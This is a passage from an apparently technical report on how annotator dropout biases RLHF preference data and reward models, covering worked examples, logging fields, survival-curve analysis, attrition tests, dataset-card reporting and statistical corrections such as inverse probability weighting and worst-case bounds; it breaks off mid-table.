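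Deleting unfinished work can make the bias worse. In the two-group example from the start of this report, 52% of the population prefers response X, but only 47.7% of those who finish do. Suppose everyone who leaves does so halfway through, and the comparison between X and Y appears at a random point in the task. If the developer keeps the judgments people made before leaving, measured support for X is 50.1%, which is too low but still a majority.

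Older datasets often lack information even about the people who contributed. According to a comparison by Kirk and colleagues, 40 people supplied feedback for OpenAI's InstructGPT, but only 19 answered questions about their background. In an Anthropic project in which 324 people tried to provoke harmful responses, 115 answered such questions. In another early Anthropic dataset, 28 people gave more than 80% of the feedback. Reward models usually learn from comparisons without regard to who made them, so an annotator who stays for a thousand comparisons has a thousand times the influence of one who leaves after the first.

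Commercial developers disclose even less. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that researchers can usually see the prompts, the responses and the preferred answer, but often lack detailed logs of which tasks went to whom.

How much these gaps matter depends on why a developer asks for people's judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: applying the designers' standards to new cases, providing evidence about a fact or about public opinion, and having some authority over the system as representatives of the public. If annotators apply the designers' standards, anyone who applies them equally well can replace a person who leaves, but if they represent the public, losing half of one group weakens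 the case for following their judgments at all. Coyne finds that technical reports often don't fully state the reasons for such design choices.

### From lost judgments to reward scores

Researchers commonly represent preference comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden quality score and that people's choices are noisy signs of the difference between two scores. It is the source of the formula that reward models use to convert a gap between scores into a probability. Reversing the formula gives the gap that a reward model should learn when a share P of the judgments favors X:

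gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

In the two-group example, X's advantage over Y is ln(0.52 / 0.48), or about 0.08, in the full population. Among the people who finish, it is ln(0.477 / 0.523), or about −0.09, so training on the finished judgments favors Y.

The size of this shift follows a simple rule. Dropout multiplies the odds in favor of X by the completion rate of people who prefer X, divided by the completion rate of people who prefer Y. Taking logarithms gives:

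**learned gap = true gap + ln(completion rate of those who prefer X / completion rate of those who prefer Y)**

The two completion rates in the example are 71.5% and 85%. The logarithm of their ratio is −0.17, which is the difference between 0.08 and −0.09.

The rule shows why the same dropout can matter for one comparison and not for another. Suppose 90% of people prefer X and the completion rates are again 71.5% and 85%. The gap falls by the same 0.17, from 2.20 to 2.02, and measured support falls from 90% to 88.3%, so the reward model still scores X clearly higher.

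When a close majority reverses, the share of people who get the response they prefer falls only slightly across the whole population, but it may fall much further in one group. If the trained model always gives response Y instead of response X, the share falls from 52% to 48% overall. In group B it falls from 80% to 20%, while in group A it rises from 40% to 60%.

Reward models are rarely trained on many judgments of the same pair. According to Zhang and colleagues, PRISM has only one annotator per prompt. The model has to learn from features that many pairs share, such as length or tone. Accidental errors tend to cancel out across pairs, because a mistake in favor of a long answer on one pair offsets a mistake against a long answer on another. But if people who like short answers are more likely to leave, the missing judgments bias all comparisons of length toward long answers.

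Experiments with wrong labels are a poor guide to the effects of dropout. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which presents a system for simulating human feedback, describes reward models trained with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels flipped. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of whether annotators notice when their choices are swapped, also uses deliberately corrupted labels. If 25% of labels flip at random, support for a response falls from 52% to 51%, and the learned gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04. Random flips cannot push majority support below 50% unless they affect more than half of the labels, but selective dropout can, even if every remaining label is correct.

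### When optimization enlarges the error

When developers train a language model against the reward model, they usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point. The strength of this penalty, often called β, largely determines how much a small reward error affects the language model.

In theory, if training continues until it reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, the probability of each response becomes proportional to:

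starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the language model initially produces X and Y equally often. The table shows how often it would produce X after training on everyone's judgments and after training only on the judgments of the people who finished.

| Penalty β | Produces X, trained on everyone | Produces X, trained on those who finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 47.7% |
| 0.4 | 55.0% | 44.3% |
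| 0.2 | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 13.6% |

With a penalty of 1, the model produces each response as often as people in the dataset prefer it, so the error remains 4.3 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.05, the same missing judgments change the model's behavior by almost 70 points.

Such weak penalties are realistic. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 in most of their experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one case, this setting produced a model that counted upward or repeated itself, so they raised the penalty to 0.2. However, they usually kept the model saved after one pass through the data, and training that stops this early may not reach the extremes in the table.

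Strong optimization can also make an error disappear. When 90% of people prefer X and dropout lowers measured support to 88.3%, a model trained with a penalty of 0.05 produces X almost every time, whether or not the missing judgments are included. Optimization therefore shrinks errors on questions where most people agree, although it enlarges them on questions that closely divide people.

Another method, best-of-n sampling, doesn't retrain the language model. The model writes several responses, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so an error that narrows the gap between two responses without changing their order has no effect, and a gap of −0.01 has the same effect as a gap of −0.09. Suppose the model writes four responses, each equally likely to be X or Y. If the reward model wrongly ranks Y higher, the user sees X only when all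 four responses are X, which happens 6% of the time, compared with 94% under the correct ranking.

Optimization can also lead a language model to produce responses unlike those the reward model learned from, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Suppose people slightly dislike length, so that every extra 100 words should lower the reward by 0.05, but because impatient annotators dropped out, the reward model raises it by 0.05 instead. Between two answers that differ by 100 words, the reward model predicts that 51% of people prefer the longer one, when the true figure is 49%. If optimization then makes answers 1,000 words longer, the reward model predicts that 62% of people prefer them to the original answers, when only 38% do.

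Zhang and colleagues saw severe drift of this kind in experiments that used an AI judge to reward particular values. With weak penalties, some models came to answer "no" to almost every statement. This shows how far optimization can move a model from its original responses, although missing annotators did not cause the drift here.

### Who is asked and which model they choose

Kirk and colleagues describe an ideal experiment that would train models on feedback from different groups, such as 100 American men, and measure how well each model served other people. Because this was beyond the scope of their paper, they instead had different samples of people choose among the 21 existing models in PRISM.

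Kirk and colleagues ran the experiment separately for the United States and the United Kingdom. In each country, they repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the national sample, or 100 people from only one group (men, white people or people aged 45 and over). For each draw, they selected the model with the highest average rating from the people drawn. They then measured how well that model served the whole national sample, as well as people who were not male, people who were not white and people under 45. They used the model's average rating out of 100 and how often people rated it highest when its response was among those they saw.

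Smaller draws were more likely to result in a worse model being chosen. One likely reason is that each participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models on average. In a draw of 10 people, only about six or seven would have rated a given model, compared with more than 60 in a draw of 100.

Groups of 100 American men tended to choose models that served the national sample less well than models chosen by groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. For any level of satisfaction, the groups from the whole sample were at least as likely to choose a model that reached it.

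Models chosen by draws of 100 white Americans appeared to be better for the national sample as a whole than those chosen by the mixed draws, but worse for people who were not white. White people made up most of the sample, so a draw of only white people may identify the majority's favorite more reliably. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would therefore have seen no reason to worry about the missing groups.

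No model was most people's top choice. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a person's top choice when it appeared, usually alongside three others. If people had liked all four equally, the chance would have been 25%.

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models using participants from one region at a time. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because PRISM has only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia, and they found that even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

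The experiment varies who is sampled rather than who drops out. Sampling only men is far more drastic than losing a few more women than men, so the results show that the choice of model is sensitive to who is counted, but not how much ordinary attrition would change it. Participants also chose their own topics, so the groups may have favored different models because they talked about different things. The American results were similar to the British ones and remained so when the researchers estimated the missing ratings.

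### Evidence from retrained models

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes annotators the way dropout does and then retrains a model. Lambert lists as still open the broader question of how a lack of diversity among annotators affects a model.

The closest evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who trained separate models on feedback from different groups. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers used DPO to train seven language models, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared: women and men, liberals and conservatives, or white and Black participants. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' responses. In a check, its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

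Responses from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than responses from models trained on men's ratings. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and the gap was about the same for white participants' ratings over Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

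These comparisons replace one group entirely with another, which ordinary dropout never does. If the effect is proportional to each group's share, dropout that reduced women from 50% to 40% of annotators would make the model about 0.35 points more toxic. This is a rough estimate because Ali and colleagues did not test mixtures, but it suggests that a moderate gender imbalance would hardly change average toxicity. Participant losses that depend directly on people's opinions could have a larger effect, because participants disagreed considerably within every group.

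Ali and colleagues also compared methods of handling disagreement, including some that discard judgments. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the original models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 24.2 points |
| Average rating of each response | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | 15.8 points |
| First rating of each response | 14.6 points |
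| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 points |

Keeping only unanimous responses removed most of the benefit. But participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so this rule discarded most of the data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of having fewer ratings from that of losing the contested ones. The averaging result is more informative because averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response, yet it preserved nearly all of the benefit. This suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information, and that majority voting did worse for reasons other than the number of labels.

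Neutral ratings may matter too. Toxicity fell by 22.5 points with a three-point scale of disagree, neutral and agree, and by 19.8 points when the researchers dropped the neutral ratings, although they call the difference statistically marginal. All these comparisons treat lower toxicity as success. They do not measure how faithfully a model reflects its annotators, some of whom may have been happy with blunter answers.

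*iREPO* (2024) reports that the number of annotators used in training (5, 9, 15 or 21) made little difference to performance, though 9 did slightly better than the rest. These annotators were AI models, so the result is weak evidence about human annotators. Performance would also be expected to vary little if all the groups had similar preferences.

Other research suggests that even a model trained on a complete dataset would not serve everyone equally well. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that steering them toward a group with prompts did not solve the problem. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared AI models' content moderation judgments with those of different groups of annotators, and found that the models' judgments were consistently far from those of the largest group, which had 169 members.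 Models from different organizations showed almost the same pattern, which suggests that the bias arose before the final stage of training, perhaps from the text that all the models learn from.

If so, bringing back lost annotators might not be enough to correct a model. But this study compared groups of different sizes rather than changing the size of any one group. A model could already serve a large group poorly and still serve it worse after half its members leave.

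Researchers could test the effect of dropout with existing data. Community Alignment records which annotator made each comparison, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could delete annotators from one group more often than from others, at rates seen in real tasks, and retrain a model on the remaining data. Comparing this model with one trained after deleting the same number of comparisons at random would separate the effect of who left from the effect of having less data. The experiment would still underestimate any bias from the original collection, because the dataset has no judgments from people who left before Meta's researchers could record any.

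## What to log and how to read the logs

To keep the judgments of people who drop out, a developer has to save their answers before they submit. Crowdsourcing platforms seldom do this. Requesters pay for finished assignments, so the platform delivers only those. On a simple task page, the answers also stay in the worker's browser until the worker presses "submit," so they are lost if the worker closes the page first.

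Before it closed, Amazon Mechanical Turk could notify requesters when a worker abandoned or returned an assignment. According to its *Elements of a Notification Message*, each message gave the event type, the time, and identifiers for the task and, where relevant, the assignment. Requesters could use these messages to count departures, but not to learn which item a worker had reached or how the worker had answered earlier items.

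### How Han and colleagues recorded unfinished work

Han and colleagues got around this restriction by putting JavaScript in the task page that sent each action to their own server as it happened. The server received a message when a worker:

- began the task
- clicked the consent button
- answered the opening question about the topic and saw the first document
- moved forward or back to another page
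- judged a document
- failed one or more quality checks
- passed all the checks and finished

Han and colleagues also collected the user agent string, a line of text in which a browser gives its name, version and operating system.

These few events were enough to show the stage at which workers stopped, but none of them records an error. A worker whose page froze at the third document would produce the same log as one who got bored there.

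Other tools record more. Dang (2016), in *MmmTurkey*, presented an open-source framework for Mechanical Turk that captured how workers used the page and the browser. Soprano describes the logger in Crowd_Frame, the software used for the fact-checking studies in the thesis. Each record contains the worker, the task, the attempt number, the type of event, a sequence number, and timestamps from both the worker's browser and the server. The attempt number matters because some workers in the study by Soprano and colleagues made as many as eight attempts before giving up. The sequence number lets an analyst put late messages back in order, delete duplicates, and detect lost records, such as when 40 and 42 arrive without 41.

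Logging costs little. Soprano estimates that handling a million log messages a month on Amazon's cloud would cost about $51 a year. In a pilot, 46 workers generated an average of 262 messages each, so a million messages a month would cover roughly 3,800 workers. Mouse movements were the most common event, so a project that left them out would log far fewer messages.

### A minimum log

The ten fields below cover the main ways a preference or values project can lose a judgment after someone accepts a task. The project doesn't need to log mouse movements or keystrokes.

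| Field | What to store | Loss it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Coded identifier, attempt number, condition, time of acceptance | People who accept but never open the page |
| Consent | When the notice appeared and what the person chose | Refusals and departures at the notice |
| Item shown | The pair, its place in the order, which response was on the left | Where people stop, and which items they saw but did not answer |
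| Answer | Each choice as soon as the annotator makes it, including ties and skips | Item nonresponse, and the earlier opinions of people who leave |
| Error | Error code, the part that failed, whether a retry worked | Technical failure |
| Response delay | Seconds until each AI response appeared, and which model wrote it | Slow responses that the software dropped, and people who left while waiting |
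| Device and browser | Phone, tablet or computer, browser family, approximate screen width | Pages that fail on particular equipment |
| Time limit | Which limit ran out, who set it, how far the annotator had got | Timeouts |
| Reason for ending | Finished, left, technical failure, timeout, withdrew consent or unknown | Dropout, as distinct from other attrition |
| Exclusion | The rule, the date and the ratings removed | Exclusion, including the removal of honest dissenters |

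The software should log an item as shown only when both responses have appeared on the screen. Otherwise, an annotator who saw one response and a loading icon will look like someone who declined to choose.

The reason a session ended is the hardest field to fill in. Crowd_Frame records when a worker closes the page and when the window gains or loses focus, but a phone that loses its connection sends no final message. Sometimes the preceding events suggest the cause. If the last record is an error code, a technical failure is likely. If the last record shows that a graphic passage had been on the screen for ten seconds, the annotator may well have chosen to leave. When the cause is unclear, the right entry is "unknown," because recording a technical failure would make the losses look more random than the evidence supports.

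Saving answers immediately does not help if the connection has already failed, so the page should keep unsent records in the browser and try to resend them later. Otherwise, the log will tend to have gaps around the failures it is meant to capture.

### Reading a table of losses

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 600 annotators to two page layouts. One shows two AI responses side by side, and the other shows one at a time with a button to switch between them. The log produces this table:

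| Layout and device | Started | Left | Technical failure | Timed out | Excluded | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, computer | 200 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 180 |
| Side by side, phone | 100 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| One at a time, computer | 200 | 22 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 170 |
| One at a time, phone | 100 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 80 |

The side-by-side layout loses 20% of its annotators, and the other layout loses 16.7%. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), so a developer who looked only at the totals would probably not investigate further.

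Among phone users, however, the side-by-side layout loses 40% and the other layout 20% (p = 0.002). Among computer users, the side-by-side layout loses fewer people, 10% compared with 15%, which is why the totals look so similar. The side-by-side layout loses 20 more phone users than the other, with 12 more technical failures, nine more people leaving and one fewer timeout. Because technical failures account for most of the difference, the developer should repair the page before raising the pay.

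### Dropout curves and survival estimates

A dropout curve plots the percentage of participants who remain at each item. A steep fall at the beginning usually means that people looked at the task and declined it, while a slow decline suggests fatigue. A sudden drop at one item may point to a faulty or upsetting question, but it appears only if everyone sees the items in the same order. When the software shuffles the pairs, the departures caused by an upsetting pair are spread across the curve, so the developer also needs a count of departures by pair.

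Reips and colleagues built dropR to draw these curves, either in a web browser or in the statistical language R. The user supplies a table with one row per participant and one column per item, and selects the column that gives the experimental condition. The software then finds the point after which each person's row is empty. Preference data need some care here:

- The columns must follow the order in which each person saw the items, so a developer who shuffled the pairs has to rearrange the answers by position.
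- The first selected column counts as 100%. Starting with the first pair would omit everyone who left at the consent notice.
- Someone who skips the final pair but submits the task looks like a dropout. A column that records each page visit, rather than each answer, avoids this mistake.

dropR also calculates a Kaplan–Meier survival estimate, a method best known from medical research on how long patients live. At each step, the analyst divides the number who leave by the number still working, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies the answers together:

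S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number who leave at a step and n is the number working when it begins. If every participant either leaves or finishes, the estimate equals the plain percentage remaining. It becomes more useful when something else cuts some people's participation short, such as a technical failure. Consider the 100 phone users with the side-by-side layout, divided into three stages for brevity:

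| Stage | Working at start | Left | Technical failure or timeout | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 100 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Pairs 2 to 10 | 82 | 6 | 6 | 70 |
| Pairs 11 to 20 | 70 | 4 | 4 | 62 |

The ordinary dropout curve falls to 62%, and the developer then excludes two more people. To estimate how many annotators would have left by choice if the page had never failed, the analyst counts only voluntary departures as events. The share remaining is then 0.900 × 0.927 × 0.943, or 78.6%, so about 21% would have left by choice. That is slightly more than the 20 who did, because some of those whose page failed would have quit later.

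This estimate assumes that people who hit an error would otherwise have left at the same rate as everyone else still working. The assumption fails if errors mostly occur on old phones whose owners were already losing patience. dropR takes the answers and the condition as input, so an analyst who wants to separate causes this way has to use the log to find why each session ended and analyze the data with a general survival package.

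dropR can compare conditions at any chosen item with a chi-square test and odds ratios. In the example, phone users' odds of not completing are 2.67 times as high with the side-by-side layout. Other tests compare whole curves. One, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between the two most different conditions, so a large gap is more likely to occur by chance in a study with many conditions.

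The R package attritevis, by Lo and colleagues, draws a similar timeline and adds a vertical line where the experimental treatment begins. Losses after that line are more worrying than losses before it. A second plot gives each participant a row. In their invented example data, participants numbered about 50 to 125 in the treatment group all disappear together, which could indicate a temporary glitch. An average over the whole study would show only a moderate attrition rate.

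### Differential and selective attrition tests

A test for differential attrition compares the rates of loss between conditions, while a test for selective attrition compares the characteristics of the people in them. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022) explain in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* why neither test can replace the other. Their evidence comes from economics, not AI feedback, but the logic applies to any randomized comparison.

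Two conditions can lose the same share of annotators but different kinds of people, as with the two rating pages that each lost 22%. Dropout rates can also differ without biasing the comparison, as when a server outage removes a tenth of one condition's annotators regardless of their views.

For a selective attrition test, Ghanem and colleagues divide participants into four groups: those who stayed and those who left, in each of the two conditions. They then compare what the groups were like at the start. Which groups have to match depends on what the researcher wants to know:

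- If the question is how the conditions compare among people who stayed, those who stayed should match across conditions, and so should those who left.
- If the question is how they compare among everyone who started, all four groups should match.

A preference dataset meant to represent the public has to meet the second standard, or its makers have to adjust for the mismatch.

Ghanem and colleagues illustrate the difference with Progresa, a Mexican program that paid poor families whose children attended school. Follow-up surveys lost about 18% of the children in both the treatment and control groups. Among the children they reached, 88% of the treatment group and 87% of the control group had been in school at the start, compared with 62% and 61% of those they lost. The comparison between the treatment and control groups therefore looks sound, but it describes only the children reached, who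 were much more likely than the missing ones to have been in school. In the same surveys, adults' employment did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.13). A developer should likewise test each kind of judgment separately, because the same losses can distort ratings of harm and leave ratings of style almost unchanged.

Most researchers examine only the people who stayed. Of the 77 field experiments with noticeable attrition that Ghanem and colleagues reviewed, 79% had a test of differential attrition and 61% had a test of selective attrition, but 68% of the selective attrition tests left out the people who had dropped out. In the layout example, phone users make up 25% of those who completed the side-by-side task and 32% of those who completed the other, a difference that falls short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.09). Among the annotators who were lost, phone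 users make up 67% for the side-by-side task and 40% for the other, which is strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.005). A developer can make the second comparison only with records of the lost annotators.

Selective attrition tests can miss differences that the recorded variables don't capture, and in small samples they can miss even large differences. Testing many variables also raises the risk of false alarms. About three quarters of the experiments that used these tests did not correct for the number of tests, and those experiments checked 17 variables on average. If 17 variables were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 58%. Ghanem and colleagues recommend choosing a few relevant variables in advance.

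### Questions at the start and at the exit

These tests need information about people who will later leave, so the developer has to collect it before the conditions diverge. It is most useful to start by having annotators make the same kind of judgment that the dataset will contain. In the layout study, each annotator could first compare two very short responses in a plain format that works on any screen. If the annotators who later leave preferred the briefer response more often than those who stay, the developer has direct evidence of bias.

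Opening questions can drive people away and produce false answers. One expert interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (Ramírez et al., 2021) was skeptical of tasks that ask workers to describe a picture and then add 25 questions about age, income and race, because workers may enjoy faking their replies. Three or four questions are probably enough, especially if the platform can supply the rest from its own profiles. Those profiles would also cover people who leave on the first page.

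Developers can also ask people whether they intend to take part seriously. Reips and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 75% of visitors who said they only wanted to look at the pages dropped out, compared with 10% to 15% of those who said they were serious. Paid annotators have a reason to claim they are serious, so the question will probably work less well on a marketplace. If the developer turns people away because of their answer, the log should record them as exclusions.

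When an annotator chooses to stop, the page can show a question about why, with options such as "too long," "something didn't work" and "the material upset me." Answering should be optional and not affect pay. A project that collects harm ratings could use the answers to start counting how many annotators leave in distress. Lo and colleagues also recommend debriefing questions and focus groups during a pilot, while there is still time to change the task.

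People who close the page or whose browser crashes cannot answer exit questions. A follow-up message through the platform can reach some people in both groups. The developer should report how many people answered and should not treat their reasons as typical of everyone who left.

### Reporting checklists and dataset cards

Checklists for reporting these numbers have existed for more than twenty years. For web surveys, the best known is CHERRIES, which appeared in *Improving the quality of Web surveys* (2004). It asks for three rates:

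| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| View rate | Unique visitors to the survey | Unique visitors to the site |
| Participation rate | People who agree to take part | Unique visitors to the first survey page |
| Completion rate | People who finish | People who agree to take part |

Eysenbach's original version had each fraction upside down, which he later corrected. Under that version, a survey that 500 of 1,000 people finished would have had a completion rate of 200%. The three rates belong together because the completion rate can be high even when many people read the consent notice and left.

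For crowdsourcing, Ramírez and colleagues drew up a longer list of details to report, including the dropout rate, steps to prevent dropout, the time allowed, the criteria for rejecting work, and the numbers of participants excluded and contributions discarded. They checked 171 papers from major computing conferences between 2013 and 2020. On average, the papers reported half of the items that applied to them, and newer papers showed no clear improvement. Only 15% explicitly gave the dates of the experiment, which readers need to match a dip in the data to a service outage.

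Political scientists have handled attrition no better, even in a journal that asks about it. Lo and colleagues examined 131 articles in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* and found that 60% did not mention attrition and another 17% reported none. Of the 33 articles that acknowledged attrition, only three clearly analyzed and adjusted for it.

AI developers often publish a dataset card, a document that describes a dataset to its users. A card for the layout study could account for everyone in one line: 600 started, 67 left, 20 had technical failures, 15 timed out, the developer excluded 8, and 490 completed. The stage-by-stage account of 1,082 participants in the voice study of GPT-4o is a good model. The card should also give:

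- the same counts by condition, device, country and language, where the groups are large enough
- the payment terms, time limits, device rules and collection dates
- each exclusion rule, when the developer adopted it and how many people it removed
- the number of skipped, tied and failed comparisons for each type of prompt
- whether the platform replaced people who left, and whether the replacements count as starts

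Where consent permits, the developer should release unfinished and excluded ratings in a separate file so that users can test other exclusion rules. Users could not do this with most of the datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered.

In the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro propose measuring the biases in a dataset, storing the results as structured data, and showing them to users, who could then decide whether to adjust for them. For lost judgments, this might mean attaching a completion rate to every comparison. A user could then see, for example, that 97% of annotators who saw a cooking question answered it but only 60% of those who saw a self-harm question did. The same volume contains a 12-item checklist for crowdsourcing by Draws and colleagues. It covers mental shortcuts that distort workers' answers, such as favoring a familiar brand,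 so it can supplement an account of attrition but not replace it.

### Consent, privacy and people outside the log

Han and colleagues asked workers to read and accept a document that explained the logging. Someone who consents to logging may still assume that closing the page deletes their unfinished answers, so the notice should say plainly that the page saves each answer immediately. A "leave and delete my answers" button would let people withdraw, and the developer could still keep an anonymous count of those who used it. For people who refuse consent, the log should also hold no more than a count.

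The notice may make some participants leave, as the required click did in Epstein and Zankich's experiment. Developers therefore have to start counting departures when the notice appears.

Device data can identify people. Crowd_Frame stores the user agent string and the IP address, which indicates a rough location. An unusual browser, an old phone model and a small town may together point to one person. Workers who use accounts registered in another country could lose their income if their address leaked. A developer who only needs to know whether phones fail more often can record "phone, Chrome, narrow screen" and discard the full string on arrival. Keystroke logs are harder to justify because they can preserve sentences that the annotator typed and then deleted.

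Published counts carry a similar risk. If a card lists one screen reader user from Portugal who dropped out, that person's colleagues may know who it was. Combining small groups protects their members but hides losses among the people for whom the page is most likely to fail. Developers could instead pool such figures across several projects.

Finally, a script in the page cannot record anyone whose browser never runs it. The script may even add to the losses, since Reips and colleagues cite an older experiment in which JavaScript in the browser caused more dropout than scripts on the server. The server can count requests for the page without relying on the script. If it receives requests from 1,000 annotators but only 960 send a "task began" message, the page probably failed for most of the other 40. Platform records can cover people lost earlier, such as the 192 in the voice study who accepted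 the task but never entered the survey. Neither record includes people who read "desktop only" in the listing and scroll past, unless the platform counts who viewed the listing and shares the figure.

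## Correcting for lost judgments

Once a log shows where judgments go missing, a developer can prevent some losses, recover some missing answers, or adjust the results statistically. Prevention and recovery should come first because they add real answers, whereas statistical methods either rely on assumptions about the missing answers or give only a range of possible results.

### Preventing losses and recovering answers

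Measurements of how well prevention works come from surveys and general online experiments, not from AI feedback. Upfront warnings, higher pay and phone-friendly layouts each reduced dropout in some of the studies described earlier, but not in others. Lo and colleagues also mention a warm-up task that makes people reluctant to waste the effort they have already put in, and cite some evidence that it works online.

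Raising the completion rate can make the bias worse if the additional finishers come from a group that is already overrepresented. In the two-group example, 90% of group A and 50% of group B finish. Suppose 1,000 people start, and a bonus persuades the 70 people in A who would have dropped out to stay. Overall completion rises from 78% to 85%, but measured support for response X falls from 47.7% to 47.1%, further from the true 52%. If the developer instead repairs a fault that was stopping 70 people in B, completion also rises to 85%, but measured support rises to 50.4%.

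Researchers do not appear to have measured how much partial pay, saved answers or fresh invitations reduce bias in preference data, but there are strong reasons to try them. If a project pays for each comparison, someone whose page fails after the twelfth pair still earns something and has less reason to avoid the next task. Saving each answer immediately keeps those twelve judgments and can undo part of the bias, as in the earlier example of people who left halfway.

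The best people to invite back are those cut off by a fault or a time limit, because many of them never chose to leave. Most of the PRISM participants whose conversations broke off during the cyberattacks came back. The page should let returning participants resume where they stopped, with the same AI responses, since a newly generated response would be a different item.

Annotators who respond to an open invitation to return are probably keener than those who ignore it, so their answers cannot stand in for everyone who left. A developer can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of the lost annotators and trying hard to reach all of them. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, tried this with 1,980 people on Mechanical Turk who had read one of two articles about political division. Ten days later,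 the researchers offered them $1 for a second survey, and 536 did not complete it. The researchers then offered $4 to 100 of the 536, chosen at random, and 72 replied.

Those 536 people dropped out between two surveys, so annotators who quit in the middle of a task may respond differently. The method also assumes that people answer the follow-up as they would have answered the first time, but higher pay or a long delay could change their answers. Anyone who withdrew consent should not be contacted and should be counted as missing.

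### Weighting by completion probability

Inverse probability weighting counts each completer as one divided by their completion probability. In the example, a completer from group A counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11 people, and a completer from B counts as 1/0.5, or 2 people. Of the 1,000 people who start, 252 completers in A and 120 in B prefer X, so:

support for X = (252 / 0.9 + 120 / 0.5) / 1,000 = (280 + 240) / 1,000 = 52%

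The correction makes the estimate less precise because it counts some people more than others. The 780 weighted completers carry about as much information as 726 unweighted ones. If only 5% of group B finished, each would count as 20 people, and the 645 completers would carry only about as much information as 148 unweighted ones. If nobody in group B could finish, for example because the project bars phones and they have no other device, weighting could not make up for their missing judgments.

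Now suppose that completion in group B also depends on the answer. Of those who prefer X, 45% finish, compared with 70% of those who prefer Y. Group B's overall completion rate is still 50%:

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 70% = 50%

The developer therefore calculates the same weights as before. But only 108 completers in B now prefer X, so support for X within the group has fallen from 80% to 72%. The plain average is 46.2%, and weighting raises it to (280 + 216) / 1,000, or 49.6%. That removes more than half of the error, but the estimate still puts support for X below 50% when a majority actually prefers it.

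The two groups' completion rates are the same in both versions, so the developer cannot use them to detect the problem. An opening comparison might reveal it. If people's opening answers matched their later preferences exactly, the developer could divide group B by opening answer, weight the two parts by 1/0.45 and 1/0.70, and recover 52%. A weaker match would remove only part of the remaining error.

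Developers can apply the same idea when training a reward model. *CausalRM* weights each training example by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that response, so feedback on responses that users rarely rate counts more. The paper reports improvements of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks, but the method also corrects for mistaken ratings, so the weighting may account for only part of the gain.

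A user who does not press "like" may dislike the response or may never rate anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this ambiguity in *ImplicitRM* by sorting the training examples into four hidden groups and deriving a training objective that is unbiased in theory.

Weights based only on the response cannot correct the bias that arises when users' satisfaction affects whether they rate. In the earlier example about flattery, pleased users rated more often than others, which raised the share of thumbs up from 60% to 82%. Giving every rating of a flattering answer the same larger weight leaves the share at 82%.

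### Assuming nothing about the missing answers

A developer who does not trust the weights can calculate the lowest and highest support that the data allow. The lowest figure assumes that none of the missing people prefer X, and the highest assumes that all of them do:

lowest = share who complete × support among completers

highest = lowest + share missing

In the first version of the example, the lowest possible figure is 0.78 × 47.7%, or 37.2%, and the highest is 37.2% + 22%, or 59.2%. In the second version, the range is 36.0% to 58.0%. Both ranges contain the true 52%, but neither shows which response most people prefer.

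Researchers can calculate these worst-case bounds using only the completed answers and the number of people who started. The width of the bounds equals the share of answers missing, so collecting more data in the same way does not narrow them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the width is four points times the share missing. When researchers compare two conditions, the widths add up, so if each condition loses 22% of its answers, the difference between them can fall anywhere in a range of 44 percentage points.

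Even wide bounds can show which option has the majority when the result is lopsided. With 78% completion, a majority above 64.1% among completers holds for the whole group, whatever the missing people prefer. For closer results, the developer can calculate how much the missing people's preferences would have to differ from the completers' to reverse the majority. In the first version, X has a true majority if more than 58% of the missing people prefer it, and a developer may have some idea whether that is plausible.

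Following up with a random sample of the missing people narrows the bounds by supplying some of their answers. Suppose about 73% of the 220 missing people in the second version prefer X, and the developer contacts a random 100 of them. The table's figures depend on the assumption that those who reply have the same average opinion as the rest of the missing people.

| Share of the 100 who reply | Lowest support for X | Highest support for X |
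|---|---|---|
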